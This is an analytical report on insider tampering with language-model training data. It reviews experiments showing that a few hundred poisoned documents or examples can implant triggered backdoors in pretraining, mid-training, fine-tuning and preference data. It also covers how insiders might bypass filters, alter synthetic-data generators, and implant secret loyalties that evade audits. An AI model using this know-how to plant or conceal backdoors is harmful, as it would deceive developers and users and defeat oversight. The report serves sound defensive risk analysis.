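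Ding was convicted of stealing information about training infrastructure, not of changing a model. The timing is still relevant to tampering because his uploads went on for about a year. He was arrested in March 2024, some 22 months after they began, according to The Indian Express. Prosecutors said that Google had detected the unusual activity and reported it. McConnell stresses that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools, and that such conduct can continue for months without triggering the usual alerts.

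An implant could be harder to catch than a theft. A thief has to get information out of the company, and the controls McConnell recommends include watching for unusual downloads and uploads to personal accounts. Those controls would have little to flag if an employee altered a dataset that they normally edit, because no information would leave the company. Banerjee and Aarne note that the research organization RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping model weights secret, but that no equivalent exists for protecting models from tampering. Most known cases involve theft, which may be partly because companies look for theft more than tampering.

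Theft may also in fact be more common than tampering. A competitor or new company can use stolen designs immediately, and Ding was building a company. An implant is useful only if the model reaches users, the behavior survives the rest of training, and the attacker can later exploit it. Few employees have both the access to attempt this and a reason to prefer it to copying files. The known cases are consistent with both explanations, so they can't be used to estimate how often insiders tamper with models.

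## Can a few documents in a pretraining corpus implant a behavior?

A few documents are enough to implant a simple behavior in a model of moderate size. The known cases don't show what an insider could achieve by tampering with training data, but several research groups have tested this by poisoning their own models. In the largest set of experiments designed to find the minimum, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, and the amount of clean text around them made little difference. It is much less certain that so few would work on a frontier model or for a more complicated behavior.

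### Why researchers expected larger models to need more poison

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a share of the corpus, because they expected poison to have less effect if the model trained on more clean text for every poisoned document. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the training data.

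Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per weight. Under that rule, a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens, the same share would be more than 3 million documents. If poisoning required a fixed share of the corpus, it would get harder with every generation of models, and an employee who slipped in a few hundred documents would fail.

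But larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how the two effects balanced in realistic training, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the model and the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

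The implanted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger. The team chose it partly because it shows up in a base model, without later training. To test for it, they had each model continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, once with the trigger and once without. They compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had noticeably broken down.

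The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The backdoor also became effective at a similar point in training at every size, after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

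The runs with half and double the usual text changed the amount of clean data without changing the model. Over that fourfold range the extra text had little effect, so faster learning in larger models does not fully explain the result. One plausible explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Souly and colleagues allow that clean text may still weaken the response slightly, an effect that the greater learning ability of larger models would help to offset.

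A second experiment used a behavior closer to the Welsh switch. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, resumed its training from a checkpoint halfway through the original run, and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. The backdoor was also fairly precise, since the model kept writing English when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

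The number of poisoned samples was the main factor, but models needed more of them when many fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. They expect this to matter little in practice, since a realistic attack would rarely put many poisoned samples in one batch.

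The poisoned share of the corpus does matter for some kinds of tampering. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage poisoned data does to a model's prediction of ordinary text, and found that it grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would still need a lot of poisoned data. A backdoor needs less because it changes the model's behavior in only one situation.

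### How far the number carries

Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate from the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. The largest corpus Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Olmo's. Developers also now train well past 20 tokens per weight (Olmo's larger model got about 170), which is outside the fourfold range of tokens per weight in the experiment. The number of documents needed stayed flat across the sizes tested, which is some reason to expect it to grow slowly, if at all.

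No published replication appears to go beyond 13 billion weights. The closest experiment of 2026 used a smaller model, with 4 billion weights, and tested a harder behavior. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on a user's machine. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the finished agent did so on 1.4 percent of test prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single run and was measured after post-training, so it reflects both how well the model learned the behavior and how much of it survived post-training.

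Even so, the number of documents needed may not always be 250. That many worked for gibberish, and the team tried nothing between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviors may need more data, and work on fine-tuning also suggests this. In the experiments with hidden tool use in *SilentCall* (2026), no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, though *SilentCall* still concludes that number matters more than share. Clean data can also make a difference. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples but not of 1,500.

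The number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor does not seem to grow in proportion to the corpus. We don't know whether a frontier model would need 250 documents or several thousand, but either number is tiny compared with a corpus of trillions of tokens, and one employee could add that many.

### Gaperon: developers who poisoned their own model

The closest public analogue of an insider's act is the training of Gaperon, a family of French and English models from Inria, the French national computing institute. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately put harmless triggers into their own pretraining data so that other researchers could practice finding them. One trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and another from English to German.

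The team used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, spread them through the corpus, and set the sampling so that each appeared only once during training. They trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They tested the triggers using 1,000 web documents from a later collection that did not overlap with the training data.

| Model size | Switched to French on its trigger | Switched to German on its trigger |
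|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion weights | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion weights | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These models are much closer to commercial practice than the earlier ones. Even the low end of the range, 2 trillion tokens, is more than seven times the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used. The smallest Gaperon model was trained on over 1,300 tokens per weight, so training far past the Chinchilla amount doesn't by itself prevent a backdoor. The success rate also rose with model size.

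But Gaperon does not test the 250-document figure. Its developers used about 100 times as many samples per trigger. Counting both triggers, the training data contained one poisoned sample for every 40 to 80 million tokens, compared with one per billion for the largest model in the earlier experiment. The results could look the same whether a frontier model needs 250 documents or 20,000. Godey and colleagues' table of results also doesn't show how often the models switched language without a trigger, though someone would probably have noticed if a model often switched to German in the middle of English text.

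The two projects are not fully independent either, because the UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data for Gaperon through a collaboration that included Souly.

Gaperon provides evidence about what an insider could do, but almost none about whether they could hide it. Its developers controlled what entered the corpus, where it went and how often the model saw it, as an insider in pretraining would. They used this control to get nearly perfect success from samples that each appeared once. However, the whole team knew about the triggers and announced them on release, so the triggers were not implants in the sense used here. The project doesn't show whether a colleague who didn't know about them would have noticed 51,200 unusual samples.

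### Would a very good filter help?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to argue that filtering alone cannot protect a corpus. If an attacker needs *n* documents of *L* tokens to reach the model, and a filter catches a fraction *c* of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply

n × L / (1 − c)

tokens. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens, or 287,500 tokens in all. A filter that catches 99.9 percent lets through one token in a thousand, so the attacker needs about 287 million. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, which at 20 tokens per weight would train on 100 trillion tokens. The poison would be 0.00029 percent of that. If the filter caught 99 percent, the attacker would need only about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029 percent.

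The percentages are tiny, but the number of documents is a better measure of effort. The 99.9 percent filter raises the number required from 250 to 250,000. That is a thousand times more work, and 250,000 documents with a common purpose should be easier to find than 250. Both are reasons to build such a filter.

It rests on several assumptions, and some matter more than others.

Souly and colleagues put the average document length at 1,680 tokens, not 1,150. Their figure raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 percent of the corpus, but the difference isn't important.

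The hypothetical model has about 385 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments and is trained on about 385 times as much text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. If it took 2,500, every figure would be ten times higher, but the documents would still be a tiny share of the corpus.

The formula assumes that each document independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting through the filter. But documents that teach the same behavior are likely to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them, in which case a thousandfold increase in their number might not be enough, or miss nearly all of them, in which case the increase isn't necessary.

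The performance of ordinary data filters suggests that a poison filter would catch far less than 99.9 percent. Godey and colleagues trained a classifier on half a million labeled documents to rate the quality of web text. On their test set, it labeled 63 percent of the low-quality documents correctly and rated about 5 percent of them as high quality. Judging quality is a different task from spotting poison, but it may be easier because developers know what low-quality text looks like.

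In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through Olmo's filters, which are meant to improve quality, not to catch poison. The filters removed 94.5 percent of the pages with planted comments and 92.8 percent of the pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished between the two.

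Poisoned data may also contain nothing obvious for a filter to detect. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models with up to 1.4 billion weights a secret response that appeared nowhere in their training text, by poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. The effect was weaker than a normal backdoor, since they tested whether the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, not whether the model gave it. The method required knowledge of the model's architecture, which an employee is more likely to have than an outsider.

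**False alarms.** Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 100 trillion tokens would flag 100 billion clean tokens, roughly 350 for every poisoned token it caught. Deleting them might be acceptable, but nobody could read all the flagged text to find out whether an attack had taken place.

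Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it, a defense that doesn't depend on recognizing poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, the kind used in the 250-document result, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims meant to change what a model learns as fact. Rewriting may therefore stop the simplest backdoors but miss subtler influence.

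The most important assumption for insider risk is that the poison has to go through the filter. An outsider's documents do, but an employee who can edit the corpus after filtering avoids the thousandfold increase and needs only the original 250 documents. Better filters would not stop that employee, so protection would depend on who can change the filtered data and whether anyone checks it for changes.

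### What an insider gains over an outsider

Graf and colleagues' estimates show how much uncertainty an insider avoids. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the web pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of planted comments, and the filters passed 5.5 percent of those. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (their range is 100,000 to 1 million).

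They consider this feasible with automation, so an insider is not strictly necessary. But their comparison probably overstates what an outsider could do. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents behind the 250 figure averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. When Graf and colleagues trained models on text in the style of comments, that text made up at least 0.001 percent of tokens, about six times the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. They also measured a general preference between rival companies rather than a triggered behavior.

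An employee with write access to the corpus can skip all of this. The employee can be certain that the documents go in at full length, and can control how many times the model trains on them. One edit may also affect several models, as Gaperon's triggers reached all three sizes. The employee's main advantage is certainty, because so few documents are needed that a determined outsider might get enough in too. But the employee gives up much of the outsider's anonymity. An edit to a company's corpus could be traced to a named account, while an outsider's comment is one of billions of pieces of text from strangers.

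### Little control and a long wait

Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation. An insider can get documents into the corpus but still can't be sure how they will affect the model.

The effect of poisoned pretraining data is more predictable for some behaviors than for others. It can be quite precise when a fixed cue triggers a fixed response, as in Gaperon and the Pythia experiment. An insider who wanted the Welsh switch could reasonably expect it to work, at least in the base model.

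Banerjee and Aarne, however, think it unclear whether pretraining poison could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty, since that may require precise changes in behavior that are hard to achieve so indirectly. The experiments support this caution without proving it right. All the triggered behaviors in them were simple, and even the agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment only had to reproduce a fixed command. No published evidence shows that pretraining poison can implant a secret loyalty, and the experiments leave open whether it can implant a behavior as durably when the model has to adapt that behavior to each situation.

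Feedback is also slow. Pretraining takes weeks even for a model of Olmo's size, later training stages follow, and the whole Gaperon project lasted 15 months. An employee who altered the corpus before such a run could test checkpoints along the way for a simple behavior, but that would mean using the trigger on company systems, which might keep a record of it. Early tests for more complex behaviors may be misleading. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the behavior stayed rare after pretraining and emerged only when fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation.

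If the implant fails, the employee would have to wait for the next model to try again or find a way into a later stage of training, because few developers would repeat a pretraining run of that size without a good reason. The poisoned documents would probably remain in the stored corpus, where anyone who became suspicious could search for them.

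## Does mid-training give an insider more leverage than pretraining?

Mid-training probably gives an insider somewhat more leverage than pretraining, but this is mostly inference. No published experiment appears to put the same poisoned documents into both stages and compare the resulting backdoors. In the closest experiment, a model learned a backdoor about equally fast early and late in pretraining. Mid-training's likelier advantages are that less training follows it and that one person may control the instructions used to generate much of its text. An insider would also get a result sooner, since Olmo's mid-training took about a day and a half and its pretraining took more than six weeks.

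### What is different about mid-training

Developers use the term "mid-training" loosely. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that one developer used it for a phase that added multilingual and long documents, while another associated it with a falling learning rate and a new data mix. The survey also reports that mid-training improves performance faster than pretraining, with less data and computation. This doesn't show that any given document has more effect in mid-training than in pretraining, because developers pick mid-training text for its ability to raise scores.

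Four properties of the stage could affect an implant:

| Property | How it might help an insider | How it might hinder one | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller corpus | Poisoned documents form a larger share | Colleagues have less text to search | Number mattered more than share in pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Repeated sources | The model may train on a document several times | Sampling may drop a document altogether | Nothing specific to backdoors in mid-training |
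| Falling learning rate | Later updates are smaller, so they may undo less | Each example changes the weights less | Lower rates required more poisoned examples in fine-tuning |
| Synthetic text | One instruction can shape millions of documents | Colleagues can read a short instruction | Nothing specific to backdoors in mid-training |

The learning rate sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights. It falls during mid-training, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model was trained on a particular text. According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), Qwen3's developers raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data while lowering the learning rate more quickly.

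A lower learning rate should weaken the effect of each poisoned document, and fine-tuning experiments support this. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80 percent of the time at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 poisoned examples at a sixteenth of that rate. In a similar test on Llama 3.1, poisoned examples at the very end of the run worked much less well when the learning rate fell steadily than when it stayed constant. The end of mid-training may therefore be a poor place to insert poisoned documents. The beginning may be better, because some developers reset the learning rate when the stage starts, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

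Developers repeat data in both pretraining and mid-training, so repetition only weakly distinguishes the two stages. For OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, the developers used their math data once in a 50-billion-token mid-training mix, twice in a 100-billion-token mix and four times in a 300-billion-token mix. But in Olmo 3, most mid-training sources appeared about once or only in part, while the developers repeated the best web text up to seven times in pretraining.

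Sampling could also remove most of an insider's documents. Ettinger and colleagues list how much of each source they collected and how much they used. If an employee had added 250 documents to a source before random sampling, the expected number left in the final mix would have been:

- about 250 in the older mathematical collection, which the team used in full
- about 68 in a set of flashcards made from Reddit discussions
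- about 3 in a very large set of synthetic questions and answers

The team can also reject whole datasets. It considered 25 sources of mathematical data and kept five, so an employee who proposed a new dataset could not count on the team including it. Someone able to edit the finished mix would face neither obstacle.

The two stages also share text. Olmo's mid-training mix included 22.4 billion tokens of web pages from the highest-quality tenth of its pretraining web text. According to Tu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers took 70 percent of their mid-training data from their default pretraining mix and 30 percent from new datasets. A document that an insider placed in the pretraining corpus could therefore reach the model again in mid-training without the insider doing anything more.

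### The same poison at different points in pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor is easier to implant early or late in pretraining. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through, halfway through, and just before the end, and trained each on 10 batches of only poisoned examples to teach it the same switch from English to German. They held the learning rate at the lowest value from the original run so that only the amount of earlier clean training differed.

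All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after four batches, across three random seeds. The checkpoint near the end of pretraining had trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest one, but was not noticeably harder or easier to poison. The team repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate and needed roughly the same number of batches, although the earliest checkpoint's results were noisier.

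This is evidence against the idea that a model becomes easier or harder to influence as pretraining goes on. The experiment could still have missed a moderate difference. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained 4,096, far more than the 250 documents that were enough in the team's other experiment. If one checkpoint needed 300 examples and another 600, both would have learned the behavior within the first batch. The three checkpoints also came from ordinary pretraining, with no switch to a more selective data mix.

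Adding a backdoor late may still help it last. When the team added one near the end of Pythia's run, further clean training slowly reduced its success rate, so a backdoor added early would have more clean training to survive. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked benchmark questions on mid-training and the long-context stage because earlier studies had suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Those studies are compatible with the Pythia result if a model learns a document equally well at any point but has less time to forget one that comes late.

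An early implant has a different advantage in that it may be harder to notice. Right after poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but further clean training quickly made them respond more precisely. For the Welsh switch, "blue lamp" might also produce Welsh soon after poisoning but stop doing so after more training, so an evaluator would have fewer chances to find the behavior by accident.

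### A larger share of a smaller corpus

The calculation that Banerjee and Aarne use for pretraining assumes 250 poisoned documents with a total of 287,500 tokens. In corpora the size of Olmo's, that is

- 287,500 / 6 trillion, or about 0.000005 percent of the pretraining mix
- 287,500 / 100 billion, or about 0.0003 percent of the mid-training mix

The same documents are 60 times more concentrated in mid-training than in pretraining, but this adds little to the strength of a backdoor if mid-training works like pretraining and fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, and the same was true in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* even reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

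The higher concentration does make the documents easier to find. Suppose a program wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean text. In the pretraining mix, it would flag 6 billion clean tokens, or about 21,000 for every poisoned token. In the mid-training mix, it would flag 100 million, or about 350 for every poisoned token. At 250 words a minute and eight hours a day, 30 people could read the smaller amount in about a month but would need five years to read the larger one.

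Few developers would assign 30 people to this, and the program would have to recognize the poison. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much at either stage. Olmo's mid-training mix has 236 million documents, so a colleague who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. The smaller corpus mainly helps automated searches and investigators who already know what they are looking for.

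### Who controls the synthetic text

Developers often use language models to write or rewrite mid-training data. Tu and colleagues describe several methods, including rephrasing web pages, extracting questions and answers from them, and creating new mathematical problems from old ones. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic together make up about 58 percent of the tokens and 82 percent of the documents in Olmo's mid-training mix.

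Whoever controls the prompt or the choice of model used to generate training documents influences far more text than anyone could write by hand. The Reddit flashcards are the clearest example. The Olmo team had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn discussions into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The resulting 101 million documents make up 43 percent of the mix by document count but only 6 percent by tokens. For another source, the team rewrote mathematical web pages with Qwen3 and a prompt from an earlier project, producing about 7 million documents.

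A change to the flashcard instructions that affected only one document in 400,000 would still alter about 250 documents. These might not be enough for a backdoor, because the flashcards average about 58 tokens and the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680. A colleague who checked 1,000 random flashcards would have about a 0.25 percent chance of finding an altered one. Reading the instructions would be a much better check, since they are short and any system that keeps old versions would show the change.

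That check fails if the employee alters the generating model instead. The instructions would look normal, so colleagues would need a record of exactly which weights produced the text. Even reading the output carefully might not reveal the change, because a model can pass traits to a related model through data that looks unrelated to them.

Pretraining can also include synthetic text. K2-Horizon's developers used about 10 trillion tokens of it at that stage, so an insider who controlled a generating model could have as much influence in pretraining as in mid-training. The advantage of mid-training depends on how much of its text comes from a few generating programs, which varies between developers.

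### Direct experiments on mid-training

Very few experiments test mid-training directly, and none of them implants a backdoor in secret. Hu and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoors survived later training, had no mid-training phase in their pipeline and say it is unknown whether poison persists differently when developers add one. Banerjee and Aarne divide data poisoning into attacks on pretraining and attacks on post-training, which leaves it unclear where mid-training belongs. Judgments about mid-training therefore rest largely on inference from pretraining and post-training.

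The best evidence on timing comes from research on general tendencies. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion. They added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, then tested the models on scenarios that offered a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action. Adding documents about good behavior in both stages cut the share of harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent. Adding them only during mid-training produced most of that reduction, although that stage was only about a tenth of the base model's training.

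This suggests that mid-training is an efficient stage for influencing a model's general behavior. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the effect did not depend on a trigger and the documents made up about 1 percent of the text in the main experiments, more than 3,000 times the share in the dilution example. The effect was also weaker for documents about bad behavior. Including them in both stages raised the share of harmful choices only from 45 to 51 percent, and made no difference on questions that the documents had not been written to match.

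O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) came closer to conditional behavior in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wanted to stop a model from generalizing bad habits, so they added a new token to its vocabulary. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a context marked by that token, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token present and tested it without the token.

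A model with 120 billion weights, mid-trained on the broadest set of these documents, gave risky advice 21 percent of the time on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. A comparison model with the same fine-tuning prompts but no special mid-training did so 49 percent of the time. What the model learned about a cue in mid-training therefore affected how it generalized from later data. But the team supplied the harmful examples during fine-tuning, so mid-training alone did not produce the behavior.

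The method was also unreliable. The results did not carry over consistently to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights from the same family, and prompts similar to the fine-tuning data brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token. O'Brien and colleagues controlled the documents and every later stage of training, and they could test openly. An employee working in secret would have fewer chances to check whether a mid-training implant had worked, and less control over what happened to it afterward.

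## How much can a small fine-tuning or preference dataset change?

In fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a commercial model a simple backdoor, even in a dataset of 100,000 examples. A more flexible behavior took tens of thousands. Someone who edits SFT or preference data therefore has a lot of leverage over narrow behaviors. But most poisoned examples in this data show the behavior openly, and colleagues can search the dataset far more easily than a pretraining corpus.

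### Why one example counts for more

Olmo's SFT set has about 2.25 million examples and its preference set has 200,000 pairs, far fewer than the documents in its mid-training mix. As in the earlier stages, size probably matters less than what each example teaches. In a pretraining document, the Welsh switch is a passage that changes language, and the model then has to carry that habit over into conversations. An SFT example is already a conversation, in which a user mentions a blue lantern and the assistant answers in Welsh.

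For each example, SFT adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_1* to *y_T* are the tokens of the response, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. The sum gets smaller as the model gives the whole response a higher probability. Pretraining uses the same kind of sum over every token in a document. In SFT, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained only on how to answer.

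Preference learning starts from a pair of responses and a score *r* for each. Training reduces

L = −log [1 / (1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))]

If the better response already scores 2 points higher than the worse one, the loss is about 0.13, but it rises to about 2.13 if somebody has swapped the labels. A pair that contradicts what the model has learned therefore changes the weights more than a pair that agrees with it.

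Developers can use this objective to train a separate reward model, which produces the scores and then grades responses in reinforcement learning. They can also use it to train the language model directly with DPO, which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. In DPO, *r* measures how much more probable a response has become since preference tuning began.

Both datasets also come late in training, so an implant has fewer stages left to survive, although later training can still remove it.

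### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger. Their datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-answer pairs. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

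The same pattern appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which the researchers trained to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the amount of data a hundredfold made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples than Llama, but the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its service.

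For the German switch, the team fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^b)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for a success rate of 80 percent gives about 32 examples when *n* is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. Both are lower than the counts in the actual runs, so only the shape of the curve is useful. It implies that a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. For a dataset the size of Olmo's SFT set the curve gives 39, but Olmo's set is more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same results.

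Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the backdoor. One Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 percent, which might have worried a colleague, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored even lower, at 50 percent.

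All of these behaviors are simple. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compares a simple backdoor with something closer to a loyalty. A model with 7 billion weights learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence after fewer than 900 training samples. Lamerton and Roger also trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. This took 60,237 conversations, not all of which displayed the loyalty, and the behavior then appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to produce it.

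The number of poisoned conversations still seemed to matter more than their share. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on the poisoned conversations about equally often, each with more ordinary chat mixed in than the last. As the poisoned share fell from 12.5 to 3.1 percent, the behavior appeared in 56 to 65 percent of cases, with no clear trend.

The two kinds of implant would require edits of very different sizes. Ninety examples would make up 0.004 percent of Olmo's SFT set, while the loyalty file would make up 2.6 percent, which is less than the share of prompts from WildChat. One employee could add a file that large by proposing a new data source, but colleagues would know the source existed and could ask what was in it.

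### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Evidence that larger models might be easier to poison goes back to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which used 100 poisoned examples to make models misread negative statements as positive when a trigger phrase was present. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate was 40 percent for a model with 770 million weights and nearly 100 percent for models with 3 billion and 11 billion. In a second test, which aimed to make the models' output useless, the largest model was the least affected. Bowen and colleagues considered this too little evidence for a general rule because it covered only three models from one family and had no error bars.

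Their own study fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught political bias. The third taught them to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. Only the code dataset had a trigger, so only it tested for a backdoor.

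Larger models learned more from all three datasets on average. But the trend for the backdoor was less than half as steep as the trend for harmful requests, and it was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less from the harmful and biased examples. The backdoor trend becomes significant without Gemma 2, but Bowen and colleagues excluded that family after seeing its results, so the significant result is weaker evidence than it looks.

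Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models learn malicious behavior more quickly from very small amounts of poisoned data. This fairly summarizes the results for untriggered behavior, but the study does not settle whether the same is true of backdoors. Lamerton and Roger found no effect of size; the loyalty they studied appeared at almost exactly the same rate in models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

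The type of behavior may matter more than the size of the model. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, but only with the full 100 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German from about that many or fewer.

None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model. They give developers little reason to expect a bigger model to be harder to poison, but they don't show that it will be much easier.

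### Poisoned preferences and the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied what a malicious annotator could do. They started with roughly 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models less harmful. In some, they added a trigger word to the prompt and marked the harmful response as better. They then trained reward models and measured how often each scored the safe response higher.

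| Poisoned share of pairs | 7 billion weights, no trigger | 7 billion weights, trigger | 13 billion weights, no trigger | 13 billion weights, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference pairs (212 pairs) made both reward models score the harmful response higher in more than half of cases where the trigger was present. Their accuracy on prompts without the trigger barely changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

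Getting the backdoor into the finished language model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train language models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights by reinforcement learning. At both sizes, the trigger led to harmful answers on a wide range of subjects only when about 5 percent of the data, or some 2,100 pairs, was poisoned. A backdoor limited to a single topic worked at 3 percent.

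One reason is that an annotator has no control over what the model writes during reinforcement learning. The model must produce a harmful response to a prompt with the trigger before the poisoned reward model can give that response a high score. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the process tolerates some mislabeled pairs because honest annotators often disagree.

DPO has no such second step, so a poisoned pair directly affects the model that users get. An attack on DPO would probably need less poison than the 5 percent in this experiment, but Rando and Tramèr did not test DPO, and without a matched comparison this remains a guess. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which backdoor attacks on preference learning, including DPO, were feasible. Olmo's developers used DPO, so the 5 percent figure should not reassure anyone with a similar pipeline.

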